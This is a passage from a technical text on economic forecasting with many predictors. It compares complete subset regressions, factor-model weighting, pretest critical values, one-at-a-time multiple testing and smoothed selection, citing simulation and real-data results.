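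Stock and Watson compared these methods on nine monthly US series with 131 predictors, forecasting from 1974 to 2003. The MSFE relative to that of the equally weighted average of one-predictor forecasts averaged 1.05 with estimated weights, 0.96 with factors and 2.16 with all predictors in one regression. Estimated weights did better than equal weights in 39% of cases. For unemployment one and three months ahead, they reduced the MSFE by 10%.

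Differences this small are hard to detect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that when two combinations use the same underlying forecasts, variation from estimating those forecasts can easily outweigh the effect of changing the weights. A standard test can distinguish the combinations only if their weights differ a great deal. This explains why estimated weights seldom show a clear advantage, and error in estimating them explains why they may be worse. *The Simulacrum* (2026) instead trains a neural network on simulated series whose true weights are known, which avoids estimating the weights from one short history.

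### Complete subset regressions

Averaging one-predictor regressions may shrink the coefficients too much, and the full regression doesn't shrink them at all. *Complete subset regressions* (Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann, 2013) allows amounts of shrinkage between the two. It estimates every possible regression with exactly k of the n predictors and averages the forecasts with equal weights. The result is the combination above when k is 1 and the full model when k equals n.

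Each predictor appears in a fraction k/n of the regressions. If the predictors are uncorrelated, each has the same least-squares coefficient in those regressions as in the regression on all n predictors, so averaging multiplies every coefficient by k/n. Ridge does the same with a suitable λ, so its error formula applies here too. If all 30 strengths are 1, the best k is 15.

When the predictors are correlated, a much smaller k is enough. The next table again uses 30 indicators with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, and separates the effect of their common movement from the effects of differences between them.

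| Predictors in each regression (k) | Share kept, uncorrelated | Share of common effect kept, correlation 0.5 | Share of differences kept, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 52% | 2% |
| 2 | 7% | 69% | 5% |
| 3 | 10% | 78% | 8% |
| 5 | 17% | 86% | 14% |
| 15 | 50% | 97% | 48% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With three predictors per regression, the average keeps most of the common effect and little of the rest. Like ridge, it therefore has trouble forecasting a target that depends on the gap between two similar series.

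Elliott and colleagues suggest two ways to choose k. One is to put the predictors' estimated correlations and a plausible size for the coefficients into a general version of the error formula and take the k with the lowest error. The other is to use the k that would have given the best forecasts so far.

With 30 predictors and k = 15 there are about 155 million regressions, but the forecaster can average a random selection of them. In simulations with 15 predictors, Elliott and colleagues found that random selections forecast almost as well as the complete set. Each regression is small, so the method also works when n exceeds T. *Complete subset regressions with large-dimensional sets of predictors* (Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann, 2015) studies this case and finds in simulations that the method balances bias and variance well when there are many weak predictors.

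Their main application in 2013 was to quarterly US stock returns, with 12 predictors such as the dividend yield, the term spread and inflation. They forecast each quarter from 1965 to 2010 using only earlier data. Out-of-sample R² is the percentage by which a method's MSFE is lower than that of the historical average return.

| Predictors in each regression (k) | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% |
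| 2 | 4.1% |
| 3 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 3.0% |
| 6 | 0.1% |
| 8 | −3.7% |
| 12 | −16.9% |

For every k up to 10, the average also beat the single regressions that AIC and BIC selected. BIC chose 2.7 predictors on average, so the averages with k = 2 and k = 3 combined regressions of about that size. Their advantage came from not having to choose predictors. For a given k, weighting the regressions by BIC instead of equally made almost no difference (4.14% against 4.10% for k = 2).

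The best k in the table can be identified only with hindsight. When Elliott and colleagues chose k each quarter from past performance, the R² for forecasts from 1970 to 2010 fell to 1.5%. The same procedure gave 0.7% for ridge, 0.3% for bagging, −1.6% for Bayesian model averaging and −2.1% for the lasso. Choosing the best single predictor each quarter gave −9.8%. The chosen k was always 2 or 3, so the choice of k was far more stable than the choice of a predictor.

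The evidence that forecasts can beat the historical average is still modest. The 1.5% has a p-value of 0.07, and Thomadakis found no significant evidence that combination forecasts of stock returns consistently beat that average.

### Weighting factor regressions

Forecasters can also average regressions that contain different numbers of factors. Cheng and Hansen (2013), in *Forecasting with Factor-Augmented Regression*, choose the weights by minimising an estimate of the combined forecast's MSFE. Suppose regression m has k(m) coefficients and receives weight w(m), with no negative weights and a total of one. The Mallows criterion is

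average squared residual of the combination + (2σ̂²/T) Σ w(m)k(m)

where σ̂² is the noise variance estimated from a large regression. The second term is a penalty on coefficients, like AIC's. Without it, the largest regression would get all the weight.

The weights shrink the components gradually. If a regression without factors gets a weight of 0.2, one with two factors gets 0.5 and one with five gets 0.3, then the first two components keep 80% of their coefficients and the next three keep 30%. (This is exact when the regressions contain only the components, which are uncorrelated.)

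The Mallows criterion assumes that the forecast errors have constant variance and no serial correlation, but overlapping forecasts have serially correlated errors. For forecasts h months ahead, Cheng and Hansen therefore recommend choosing the weights by leave-h-out cross-validation, which forecasts each date from regressions that omit the observations fewer than h months away. They prove that, in large samples, both criteria are unbiased estimates of the MSFE for any fixed set of weights, even though the factors are estimated. They don't prove that minimising either criterion gives the best weights.

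They also simulated a dataset with 100 predictors, 100 observations and four factors, of which only the second and fourth mattered for the target. In one case, with forecasts eight periods ahead and strong serial correlation, cross-validation averaging had an MSFE about 10% lower than selecting one regression by BIC or cross-validation, 7% lower than Bayesian model averaging and 3% lower than Mallows averaging.

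Equal weights did well in some versions of this simulation and badly in others, depending on how many lags the largest regression contained. They shrink coefficients strongly only when all the regressions are small. Averaging 51 regressions with 0 to 50 factors keeps 98% of the first factor's coefficient and about half of the twenty-fifth's, for a total equivalent to 25 full coefficients. Doubling the size of the largest regression would double that total.

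On 143 quarterly US series, Cheng and Hansen compared their forecasts with one that always uses the first five factors. With cross-validation weights, their median root mean squared error was 1.5% lower than that of the five-factor forecast four quarters ahead, but 0.3% higher one quarter ahead. The five-factor forecast requires no weights and also beats pretests on most of these series.

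## If predictors must be dropped

James–Stein, factor forecasts and forecast combination all require this month's value of every indicator, which isn't always practical. Collecting and checking thirty series takes money and staff time. A central bank can also explain a forecast based on four indicators more easily than one based on 30 small coefficients. Fewer things can go wrong with a short model, too. If a statistics office changes how it measures hours worked, a forecast that doesn't use hours is unaffected.

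The accuracy lost by using a short model depends on how unequal the predictors are in strength. In the earlier comparison, when five indicators were strong and 25 were weak, a 5% pretest added only 0.03σ² more to the MSFE than James–Stein did. Many forecasters would accept that loss in return for a short list. When every indicator had a strength of 2, the pretest added 0.40σ² more. The loss also depends heavily on the critical value.

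### Choosing the critical value

Castle and colleagues argue for looser tests than the usual 5%. They start from the break-even rule that a predictor is worth keeping if its strength, τ, exceeds 1. A squared t-statistic averages about 1 + τ², which is 2 at break-even. Using √2 as the critical value gives a 16% test, the same cut-off as AIC.

Testing at the 16% level instead of the 5% level raises the pass rate from 16% to 34% for a predictor of strength 1 and from 51% to 72% for one of strength 2, but irrelevant predictors also pass about three times as often.

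The step from τ² = 1 to c² = 2 is a rule of thumb and doesn't come from minimising the forecast error. The formula that Castle and colleagues use for the MSFE after selection also makes loose tests look too cheap. It is

p × (MSFE with the predictor) + (1 − p) × (MSFE without it)

This is the error of the coin toss described earlier, which is lower than the error of a t-test when the predictor is irrelevant. With 50 observations and one irrelevant predictor, their formula gives an MSFE after a 16% test that is 1.6% lower than if the predictor is always kept. The exact formula for the pretest's error, given earlier, gives an MSFE only 0.8% lower.

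The same exact formula gives the amount that each test level adds to the unavoidable noise with 30 uncorrelated predictors and 120 observations:

| Strengths of the 30 predictors | 1% test | 5% test | 16% test | 32% test | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.02σ² | 0.07σ² | 0.14σ² | 0.20σ² | 0.25σ² |
| One of 3, the rest 0 | 0.05σ² | 0.08σ² | 0.15σ² | 0.20σ² | 0.25σ² |
| Five of 3, the rest 0.5 | 0.22σ² | 0.20σ² | 0.21σ² | 0.23σ² | 0.25σ² |
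| Ten of 2, the rest 0 | 0.29σ² | 0.25σ² | 0.23σ² | 0.24σ² | 0.25σ² |
| All 1 | 0.30σ² | 0.31σ² | 0.30σ² | 0.28σ² | 0.25σ² |
| All 2 | 0.84σ² | 0.61σ² | 0.41σ² | 0.31σ² | 0.25σ² |
| All 3 | 0.88σ² | 0.49σ² | 0.32σ² | 0.27σ² | 0.25σ² |

Moving from a 5% to a 16% test increases forecast error by 0.07σ² when every candidate is worthless and reduces it by 0.20σ² when every strength is 2. A forecaster with no idea of the strengths should probably use the 16% test. One who is confident that only one or two of the 30 candidates matter should use a 1% test.

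Castle and colleagues also ran simulations with an automatic search program called Autometrics, whose results don't depend on the coin formula. The next table gives the MSFE relative to an autoregression, which forecasts the target from its own past. In these simulations, the forecaster knows the predictors' values, as with the lagged indicators in the inflation example, and the relationships between the variables stay the same.

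| Test level | Weak predictors | Mixed strengths | Strong predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 1.13 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 1.16 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 16% | 1.19 | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| 32% | 1.25 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| Full model | 1.34 | 1.18 | 1.08 |

The full model did worst in every column. When selection helped at all, the best level was 1%, far stricter than the theoretical recommendation of 16%. This is probably because the theory covers a single doubtful predictor, while the simulations include many irrelevant ones, each of which does more harm under a loose test. With weak predictors, no level beat the autoregression.

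### When a predictor shifts

The case for looser tests is stronger when the economy changes. Castle and colleagues also simulated breaks in the predictors, such as a sudden jump in a predictor's mean. When the breaks were in useful but weak predictors, the MSFE relative to the autoregression was 0.74 with a 1% test, 0.57 with a 5% test, 0.50 with a 16% test and 0.49 with the full model. The target moves with the useful predictors, so a forecaster who drops them misses the change.

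Keeping an irrelevant predictor makes the forecast worse if that predictor shifts. The shift doesn't affect the target, but it moves the forecast because the predictor's estimated coefficient is never exactly zero. After a shift of four standard deviations, the error from a wrong coefficient is about 17 times its usual size.

An earlier version of the study shows both effects. It has eight useful predictors with strengths from 0.5 to 4, seven irrelevant ones and 100 observations. The noise variance is 1, and some or all of the predictors' means shift by four standard deviations in the month of the forecast. The MSFEs are:

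| Predictors that shift | Useful predictors known in advance | 5% test | 16% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| Useful ones | 1.55 | 2.55 | 2.22 |
| Irrelevant ones | 1.13 | 1.55 | 1.70 |
| All | 1.54 | 2.73 | 2.50 |

The full model is much more exposed than the autoregression to breaks in irrelevant predictors. In the published simulations, when a large break hit only those predictors, the full model's MSFE was 6.7 in the weak-predictor case and 13.5 in the strong-predictor case, compared with 1.15 and 1.43 for the autoregression. This is the best evidence for the claim that a short model is more robust, but it covers only breaks in irrelevant predictors, and a forecaster can't tell in advance which predictors those are.

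These results assume that the forecaster can see the shifted values. If the regression uses same-month values that the forecaster must also predict, an unforeseen break dominates the error and the test level hardly matters. Castle and colleagues recommend a test level of 10% to 16% for forecasters unsure of these conditions, with about 10% for their 15 predictors and 16% for two. They also found that averaging the selected model's forecast with those of simpler models, including an autoregression, ranked best across their experiments.

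### Thresholds that rise with the number of candidates

A 16% test is hopeless with 1,000 candidates, because about 160 irrelevant ones would pass. In 2018 Chudik, Kapetanios and Pesaran proposed a procedure for such lists, called one covariate at a time multiple testing (OCMT). Its steps are:

1. Regress the target on each candidate alone.
2. Keep every candidate whose t-statistic exceeds a critical value that depends on n.
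3. Regress the target on the kept predictors plus each remaining candidate in turn, and keep any that pass a higher critical value.
4. Repeat step 3 until no more candidates pass, then estimate the final regression by least squares.

No regression contains all the candidates, so n can be far larger than T. The critical value, as Grivas, Mandrup and Sauri (2026), in *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting*, set it out, is

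c = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2an^δ))

where α is the nominal test level, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, a is a positive constant and δ is at least 1 in the first stage and higher later. With α at 5%, a = 1, and δ at 1 and then 2, the formula gives:

| Candidates (n) | Critical value, first stage | Critical value, later stages | Strength 3 passes first stage | Strength 5 passes first stage |
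|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.14 | 4.03 | 44% | 97% |
| 200 | 3.66 | 4.85 | 25% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 5.45 | 15% | 83% |

If all the candidates are unrelated to the target, the average number that pass the first stage is only about 0.05, however long the list. A first stage this strict also rejects most predictors of strength 3.

OCMT recovers some of that loss when useful predictors are correlated, because the coefficient on each one tested alone includes part of the others' effects. Suppose ten of 200 indicators have equal coefficients and pairwise correlations of 0.5, and each would have a strength of 1 if they were uncorrelated. In a regression on all ten, each has a strength of 0.74 and passes a 5% test about 11% of the time. Tested alone, each has a strength of about 5 and passes the critical value of 3.66 in about 91% of samples.

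But an eleventh indicator with a true coefficient of zero and the same correlations would also pass in about 79% of samples. Such a predictor is called a pseudo-signal. OCMT is designed to exclude candidates unrelated to the target, and it keeps many pseudo-signals. These harm the forecast less than pure noise does, since they carry some of the same information as the true predictors, but they make the list longer and harder to interpret.

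### What one-at-a-time testing assumes

*Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability* (Chudik, Pesaran and Sharifvaghefi, 2023) proves that the probability of OCMT selecting all the sufficiently strong predictors and no pure noise tends to one as the sample grows. The result depends on two conditions that matter to an economic forecaster.

Under one of the theorem's conditions, a coefficient may shrink towards zero as T grows, but only more slowly than 1/√T. Econometricians use exactly that rate to model weak predictors, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Chudik and colleagues say that OCMT can't tell weak predictors from noise unless they are sufficiently correlated with a stronger predictor.

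The other condition is that the number of pseudo-signals grows no faster than √T. It fails when common factors drive all the candidates, as the business cycle drives most activity indicators, because nearly every candidate is then correlated with the target and passes. A generalised version of OCMT, which *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) attributes to Sharifvaghefi, handles this case by extracting principal components from the candidates and including them in every regression. A candidate then passes only if it adds explanatory power beyond the common factors.

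OCMT can also miss predictors with large coefficients. A predictor's own effect can be cancelled out by what it picks up from correlated predictors, leaving a total effect of zero, so it fails when tested alone. *High Dimensional Time Series Regression Models* (2023) describes OCMT's later stages as a remedy for these hidden signals, because their own effect appears once the correlated predictor is in the regression.

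The remedy works only if at least one predictor passes the first stage. Suppose the target depends on the gap between two interest rates that have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. If each rate has a strength of 4 in a regression on both, its strength is only about 0.86 when tested alone. With 30 candidates, each rate passes the first stage in about 1% of samples, so OCMT almost always drops both. A forecaster who suspects that a gap matters should add the gap itself to the candidates.

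The lasso's theory limits how strongly the candidates may be correlated with each other, whereas OCMT's limits how many may be correlated with the useful ones. OCMT also needs no cross-validation.

Chudik and colleagues use OCMT to study selection when coefficients change over time. They advise giving all observations equal weight when selecting predictors, because selection with such high critical values needs as much data as possible, and giving recent observations more weight only when estimating the final regression. Giving recent data more weight during selection worsened their forecasts of 28 stock returns and of output growth in 33 countries. OCMT with equal weights at the selection stage forecast better overall than the lasso and boosting, which builds up a forecast in many small steps.

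### Adding one predictor per round

Boosting with multiple testing, a procedure from 2026, adds only one predictor per round. It picks the most significant candidate, provided it passes a critical value adjusted for the number of tests, then retests the others with that predictor in the regression. A candidate that was significant only through its correlation with the chosen predictor will usually fail the retest, so the procedure removes most pseudo-signals. It is essentially forward selection with a very strict stopping rule.

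Grivas and colleagues compared it with five other methods on electricity prices in six European markets. They forecast the next day's hourly prices for 1,461 days from 2022 to 2025, selecting predictors again each day using the latest 731 days of data. The lasso and the elastic net were more accurate on average than both versions of OCMT. Boosting with multiple testing was about as accurate as the lasso and used less than a tenth as many predictors.

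This result is encouraging for a forecaster who needs a short model, but electricity prices have strong and regular drivers, such as yesterday's price and forecast demand, and 731 days is a fairly long sample. A rule this strict would find few of the weak predictors in a regression for monthly inflation. OCMT did poorly against the lasso here but well in Chudik and colleagues' applications, which also suggests that the ranking of methods depends heavily on how the candidate predictors are correlated.

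### Testing whether any candidate helps

Before selecting from a long list, a forecaster may want to know whether any of the candidates is useful. A joint F-test can be used for this only when n is well below T. *Out of Sample Predictability in Predictive Regressions with Many Predictor Candidates* (Gonzalo and Pitarakis, 2023) proposes a test based on past forecast errors that works even when n exceeds T and when some predictors are very persistent.

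Gonzalo and Pitarakis make one series of pseudo out-of-sample forecasts from the mean alone and another from each one-predictor regression, then compare their MSFEs. Comparing these MSFEs directly fails because the models are nested. If a predictor is useless, the two sets of forecast errors become identical in large samples, and the difference in MSFEs and its variance both go to zero. They therefore split the errors of the mean-only forecasts into two periods of unequal length and use the simple average of the two periods' MSFEs. That average has a different sampling error from the overall MSFE, so its difference from the predictor's MSFE keeps a positive variance. They divide each difference by its standard error and average the results over all the candidate predictors. If none of the predictors helps, the final statistic has a standard normal distribution.

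Averaging has the same problem as the F-test, since one good predictor among 200 moves the average only slightly. Gonzalo and Pitarakis add a transformation to make the test more powerful. If the test rejects, a second procedure identifies the single predictor that improves the forecasts most. In their application to US economic activity, new manufacturing orders stood out.

As with the usual t-test, a rejection doesn't show that estimating the coefficient is worth the cost.

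### Selecting by past forecast errors

Many forecasters skip the tests and choose the model that would have forecast best in the past. In the recursive version, they make pseudo out-of-sample forecasts with each candidate model, estimating it on a sample that grows at each date. They then choose the model with the smallest total squared error and re-estimate it on the full sample. Hirano and Wright compare this with the split-sample scheme described earlier, where they use AIC to choose the model on the first part of the data.

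Both methods waste information, though they are appealing because they imitate real forecasting. The waste is obvious in the split-sample method but less so in the recursive one. Suppose two samples give the same full-sample estimate for a predictor, with a t-statistic of 1.5, but by chance the relation looks strong early in one sample and late in the other. Recursive selection may keep the predictor in one case and drop it in the other. If the true coefficient is constant, the timing is noise and shouldn't affect the decision. Hirano and Wright prove that in large samples this noise remains in both methods' estimates but does not affect selection by AIC on the full sample.

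Averaging can remove the noise. Bagging does this by resampling, which shuffles the timing. Resampling also varies the full-sample estimate, so bagging smooths the jump at the critical value too. Hirano and Wright propose another method that holds the full-sample estimate fixed. It simulates many random histories that all produce that estimate, applies the selection rule to each and averages the resulting coefficients. They call this Rao–Blackwellization, after a theorem that averaging out irrelevant randomness never raises the expected loss when the loss function is convex, as squared error is. Bagging lacks this guarantee, and it requires resampling the data, which their method avoids. That is convenient when observations are serially correlated.

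In the supplement to *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, Hirano and Wright (2017) average the mean squared error for one predictor over a range of strengths, weighting each strength equally. The errors are in units of σ²/T.

| Method | Strengths −6 to 6: plain | Bagged | Rao–Blackwell | Strengths −3 to 3: plain | Bagged | Rao–Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
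| AIC | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| Recursive | 1.75 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.52 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| Split-sample | 2.43 | 1.40 | 1.63 | 2.08 | 1.16 | 1.55 |

Without smoothing, recursive selection has 75% more estimation error than the full model over the wider range, and split-sample selection has more than twice as much. Smoothing removes most of this increase. Over the narrower range, bagged recursive selection beats the full model, but the lasso does better still, with 0.83 times the full model's error.

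The average error of 1.16 for AIC follows from treating every strength as equally likely. The best guess at a predictor's strength is then its t-statistic, so setting the coefficient to zero adds t² to the expected error. Integrating t² from −c to c, where c is the critical value, gives 2c³/3. Dividing by the range of 12 gives an average increase of 0.16 for AIC, where c = √2. The same calculation gives an average error of about 1.42 for a 5% test and 1.95 for a 1% test. So a forecaster who thinks that large strengths are as likely as small ones should never drop anything. Selection helps only if many candidates have strengths close to zero.

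### When smoothed selection beats the full model

Hirano and Wright also look at sparse cases, with up to six candidates of which only one or two matter. With four or more candidates and one useful predictor, split-sample selection with either kind of smoothing beats the full model, James–Stein and AIC (bagged or not), however strong that predictor is. With two useful predictors among four or more candidates, bagged split-sample selection still always beats the full model. Bagging makes AIC worse when there are five or six candidates and only one is useful.

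Their simulations with a single predictor and 100 observations help explain why the worst method becomes the best. The table gives the error beyond the unavoidable noise, in the same units as before. In the last two columns, the coefficient follows a random walk, and by the end of the sample it has typically moved by about two or four standard errors.

| Method | Coefficient always zero | Slow drift | Fast drift |
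|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 0.58 | 2.40 | 6.30 |
| AIC, bagged | 0.66 | 2.13 | 6.00 |
| Recursive | 0.53 | 2.19 | 6.00 |
| Recursive, bagged | 0.49 | 2.10 | 6.35 |
| Recursive, Rao–Blackwell | 0.35 | 2.19 | 6.50 |
| Split-sample | 0.31 | 3.24 | 9.92 |
| Split-sample, bagged | 0.20 | 2.37 | 6.97 |
| Split-sample, Rao–Blackwell | 0.09 | 2.69 | 7.45 |

An irrelevant predictor adds less forecast error under the split-sample method than under AIC because the final estimate comes from new data, and smoothing then removes most of the remaining error. With several irrelevant candidates, this reduction outweighs the method's poorer handling of the one relevant predictor.

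Forecasters often choose models by past forecast errors because coefficients can drift. When coefficients drifted, the recursive method beat AIC, but only by 5% to 9%, and bagged AIC did about as well. Split-sample selection was clearly worse because it chooses the model from the oldest data.

Smoothing by averaging over many selections usually leaves every predictor with a nonzero coefficient, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a short model. Rao–Blackwellized recursive selection is an exception, at least with one predictor. It sets the coefficient to zero when the t-statistic is small and shrinks it smoothly otherwise, much as the lasso does. The split-sample version can reverse the sign of a small coefficient. If the full-sample estimate is near zero, the predictor passes the t-test in the first half only when its estimate there is large, so the second-half estimate must have the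 opposite sign.

### Which rule suits which case

The right rule depends on what the forecaster believes about the candidates before testing them:

| Situation | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|
| n is below about a tenth of T, and most candidates are probably useful | Keep them all, or test at 16% to 32% |
| n is a larger share of T, and the strengths are unknown | Backward elimination at 10% to 16% |
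| n is a larger share of T, and only a few strong predictors are likely | Backward elimination at 1% to 5% |
| n is near or above T, with a few strong predictors | One-at-a-time testing, or adding one predictor per round, with a critical value that rises with n |
| The same, but all the candidates move together | Include common factors in every test, and add any plausible gaps to the candidates |
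| n is near or above T, and many predictors are weak | No selection rule works well; use factors or ridge instead |
| Useful predictors may shift | Test at 10% to 16% |
| Irrelevant predictors may shift | Use a stricter test, and average the forecast with an autoregression |
| Coefficients drift | Select on the full sample with equal weights, then give recent data more weight in estimation |
| A handful of candidates, of which one or two matter, and the list needn't be short | Smoothed split-sample selection |

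The cut-offs for n/T are rough. If two rows apply and conflict, as when any series might shift, a 10% test is a sensible compromise.

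## What comparisons on real data have found

The accuracy of forecasts made after pretesting depends on the strengths of the predictors, which forecasters can't observe. So researchers usually judge which method suits economic data by comparing the errors of several methods in pseudo out-of-sample tests. The results depend a good deal on how they set up the tests.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

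The researcher has to repeat the selection at every forecast date so that the tests never use the evaluation months. With a long list of candidates, selecting once on the full sample can reverse the result. Suppose there are 144 useless, uncorrelated indicators, and the forecaster estimates on the first 120 months and evaluates on the next 120. If separate 5% tests use all 240 months, the pretest appears to have an MSFE about 8% below that of the mean. If they use only the first 120, its measured MSFE is about a third above that of the mean. Selecting once on the full sample also makes useful predictors more likely to pass. One with a strength of 3 in 120 months has a strength of 4.2 in 240, so it passes in 99% of samples instead of 85%.

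The same rule applies to the critical value, the ridge penalty, the number of factors and any other setting. It also applies to a pretrained forecasting model if its training data run past the forecast date.

Ideally, comparisons should use the figures that were available at the time of each forecast, since statistical offices revise output and employment figures for years. Garcia, Medeiros and Vasconcelos (2017), who forecast Brazilian inflation, define real-time forecasting this way. But many comparisons use revised data. Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017), in *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment*, do so because real-time records don't exist for all of their series. Using revised data probably favours methods that rely on activity indicators, whose first published values are less accurate.

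The benchmark should be simple but hard to beat, as Leroux and colleagues' forecasts of changes in US consumer price inflation show. Three months ahead, the average of all their forecasts had an MSFE 4% below that of an autoregression but 20% above that of an ARMA(1,1) model, which uses only the latest change in inflation and the latest forecast error. If the autoregression had been the only benchmark, the extra predictors would have seemed to help.

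A comparison needs several targets and periods. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, reviews evidence that the value of economic predictors changes over time. Oil prices, for instance, were an important predictor of stock prices in the 1970s but not later. The predictors that would have helped to forecast the recession of 2007–09 differed from those that work in normal times. Rossi also notes that out-of-sample tests don't rule out data mining, because a researcher can try many models and report the one that happened to do well.

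### Pretesting uncorrelated components

The comparison in Stock and Watson (2012) meets most of these conditions. They forecast 143 quarterly US series, including output, employment, prices, interest rates and exchange rates, for 1985 to 2008. At each date they took the latest 100 quarters, removed the effect of the target's own past, and calculated 50 principal components from 109 of the series. They then chose each method's settings by cross-validation within those 100 quarters, and the pretest's only setting is the critical value.

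Their benchmark forecast comes from a regression on the first five components without shrinkage. The table gives each method's median root MSFE relative to that forecast and the number of series on which the method beat an autoregression with four lags.

| Method | One quarter ahead | Two quarters | Four quarters | Series on which it beat the autoregression, one quarter | Same, four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
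| Full model, 50 components | 1.110 | 1.087 | 1.066 | 13 | 18 |
| Pretest | 1.048 | 1.030 | 1.048 | 33 | 29 |
| Bagged pretest | 1.022 | 1.011 | 1.016 | 45 | 40 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.014 | 1.009 | 1.014 | 51 | 39 |
| First five components | 1 | 1 | 1 | 85 | 53 |
| Autoregression | 1.007 | 0.990 | 0.980 | – | – |

Squaring the one-quarter figures gives median MSFEs that exceed the five-factor forecast's by 23% for the full model, 10% for the pretest, 4% for the bagged pretest and 3% for Bayesian model averaging. Smoothing the include-or-drop decision, as the last two methods do, therefore removed more than half of the pretest's disadvantage. At all three horizons, the pretest had a larger error than the five-factor forecast on more than three-quarters of the series.

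For most series, the components beyond the fifth apparently weren't valuable, so these results don't show how a pretest would perform if they were. For total employment, every estimated weight function gave substantial weight only to components with t-statistics above about 3.2. The shrinkage methods therefore nearly reproduced the five-factor forecast, with some extra noise from estimating which components to use.

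The number of components that the tuned pretest kept varied widely across series. Stock and Watson report the size of the weights when they estimated the settings on the full sample with 100 components, and we can convert these figures into counts because a pretest's weights are all 0 or 1. The pretest kept about two components for the median series, none for 31 of the 143 series, and about 66 or more for one series in twenty. Some of this range probably reflects real differences between series. But Stock and Watson note that the cross-validation error hardly changes with the settings for many hard-to-forecast series, so the choice of critical value for those series is close to arbitrary.

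The general ranking had exceptions. For the six series on inventories and new orders, the median root MSFE one quarter ahead was 0.973 for the pretest, 0.938 for bagging, 0.920 for Bayesian model averaging and 1.020 for the autoregression, so the later components seemed to help. Four quarters ahead the advantage was gone, with the pretest at 1.046 and the autoregression at 0.932. For the six housing series, the pretest and the autoregression both had a median of 0.973 one quarter ahead, so this isn't evidence that selecting components was useful.

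The evaluation period may also have put the shrinkage methods at a disadvantage. It covers the Great Moderation, when most US series were less volatile and less predictable than before, and 100 quarters is little data for estimating 50 coefficients and choosing a critical value. Stock and Watson therefore also estimated the errors by cross-validation on the full sample from 1960. By that measure, the typical shrinkage forecast was slightly more accurate than the five-factor forecast. This measure is too favourable to shrinkage because it uses the same errors to choose the settings and to judge them, so the true difference in accuracy probably lies between the two estimates. Stock and Watson conclude that the typical shrinkage forecast is about as accurate as the five-factor forecast, which seems right to me for bagging and Bayesian averaging, given both measures.

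The study measures only part of the accuracy that pretesting loses in practice. It tests principal components, which are uncorrelated, so one can't stand in for another, and it tunes the critical value, which avoids the losses from a badly chosen one. The loss it measures therefore comes mainly from giving each coefficient a weight of 0 or 1. When a forecaster runs 5% tests on 50 correlated indicators, the selection can also switch between near-duplicates, as described earlier.

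### What a fixed critical value does

An earlier version of the same research, from 2005, shows how much the tuning matters. Stock and Watson forecast nine monthly US series over 1974 to 2003. They bagged the pretest with fixed critical values, using the components of about 130 predictors. The MSFE of bagging, relative to that of an equally weighted average of one-predictor forecasts, averaged 1.54 with a critical value of 1.96 and 1.28 with 2.58. The relative MSFE of the autoregression averaged 1.10.

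The weight function explains most of this. With a critical value of 1.96, bagging keeps at least 28% of every coefficient. If all 130 components were useless, that would add as much error as estimating about 49 coefficients in full. With a critical value of 2.58, the equivalent number of coefficients falls to about 20. The bagged forecasts had a correlation of 0.96 with those from the full regression, so at 1.96 bagging was hardly selecting.

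Even the 5% level was far too loose for 130 components of which only a few matter, so it is risky to apply a conventional test level to a long list.

### Selecting among the indicators themselves

Kim and Swanson (2010), in *Forecasting Financial and Macroeconomic Variables Using Data Reduction Methods*, studied a situation closer to that of a forecaster selecting from a list of correlated indicators. They used 144 monthly US series to forecast 11 targets, including unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the S&P 500 stock index, from June 1984 to May 2009. They repeated all selection and estimation every month.

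One of their benchmarks adds at most six indicators, chosen by BIC, to an autoregression. Like a t-test pretest, it either includes or drops each raw series. The table gives the median MSFE across the 11 targets, relative to an autoregression, for this benchmark and some alternatives, all using a sample that grows over time.

| Method | One month ahead | Three months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
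| Up to six indicators chosen by BIC | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Factors added to an autoregression | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Bagged components, c = 1.96 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Ridge on components | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Simple average of 13 methods | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The one-month-ahead factor forecast beat the selected indicators on 10 of the 11 targets. At the longer horizons the two did about equally well, and neither improved much on the autoregression. The simple average beat the selected indicators more reliably, in 26 of the 33 combinations of target and horizon, even though the selected-indicator forecast was one of the 13 it averaged.

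The exception at one month was output, for which the selected indicators had a relative MSFE of 0.84. But output figures are quarterly, so Kim and Swanson interpolated them to get monthly values. They suggest that the interpolation may explain some unusual results for this target.

Kim and Swanson also applied bagging directly to the 144 indicators, with poor results. One month ahead, the relative MSFE ranged from 1.14 for personal income to 13.78 for employment, compared with 0.92 to 1.37 for bagged components. These results are weak evidence about bagging itself, because Kim and Swanson didn't resample the data. They used the formula for the bagged weights, which holds only when the predictors are uncorrelated. The estimation samples also started at only 144 months, the same as the number of indicators, so the least-squares coefficients that the formula shrinks were probably very imprecise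 at first.

They conclude overall that model averaging performs surprisingly poorly and that hybrids of factors and shrinkage do best. But in their own results with growing samples, the simple average had the lowest MSFE in 15 of the 33 cases, more than any other method, while bagging had the lowest in three and the plain autoregression in none. Counting wins is a crude measure, because with dozens of methods compared, which one wins for each target is partly a matter of luck, and a forecaster couldn't have known the winner in advance.

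### T-tests on factors and before factors

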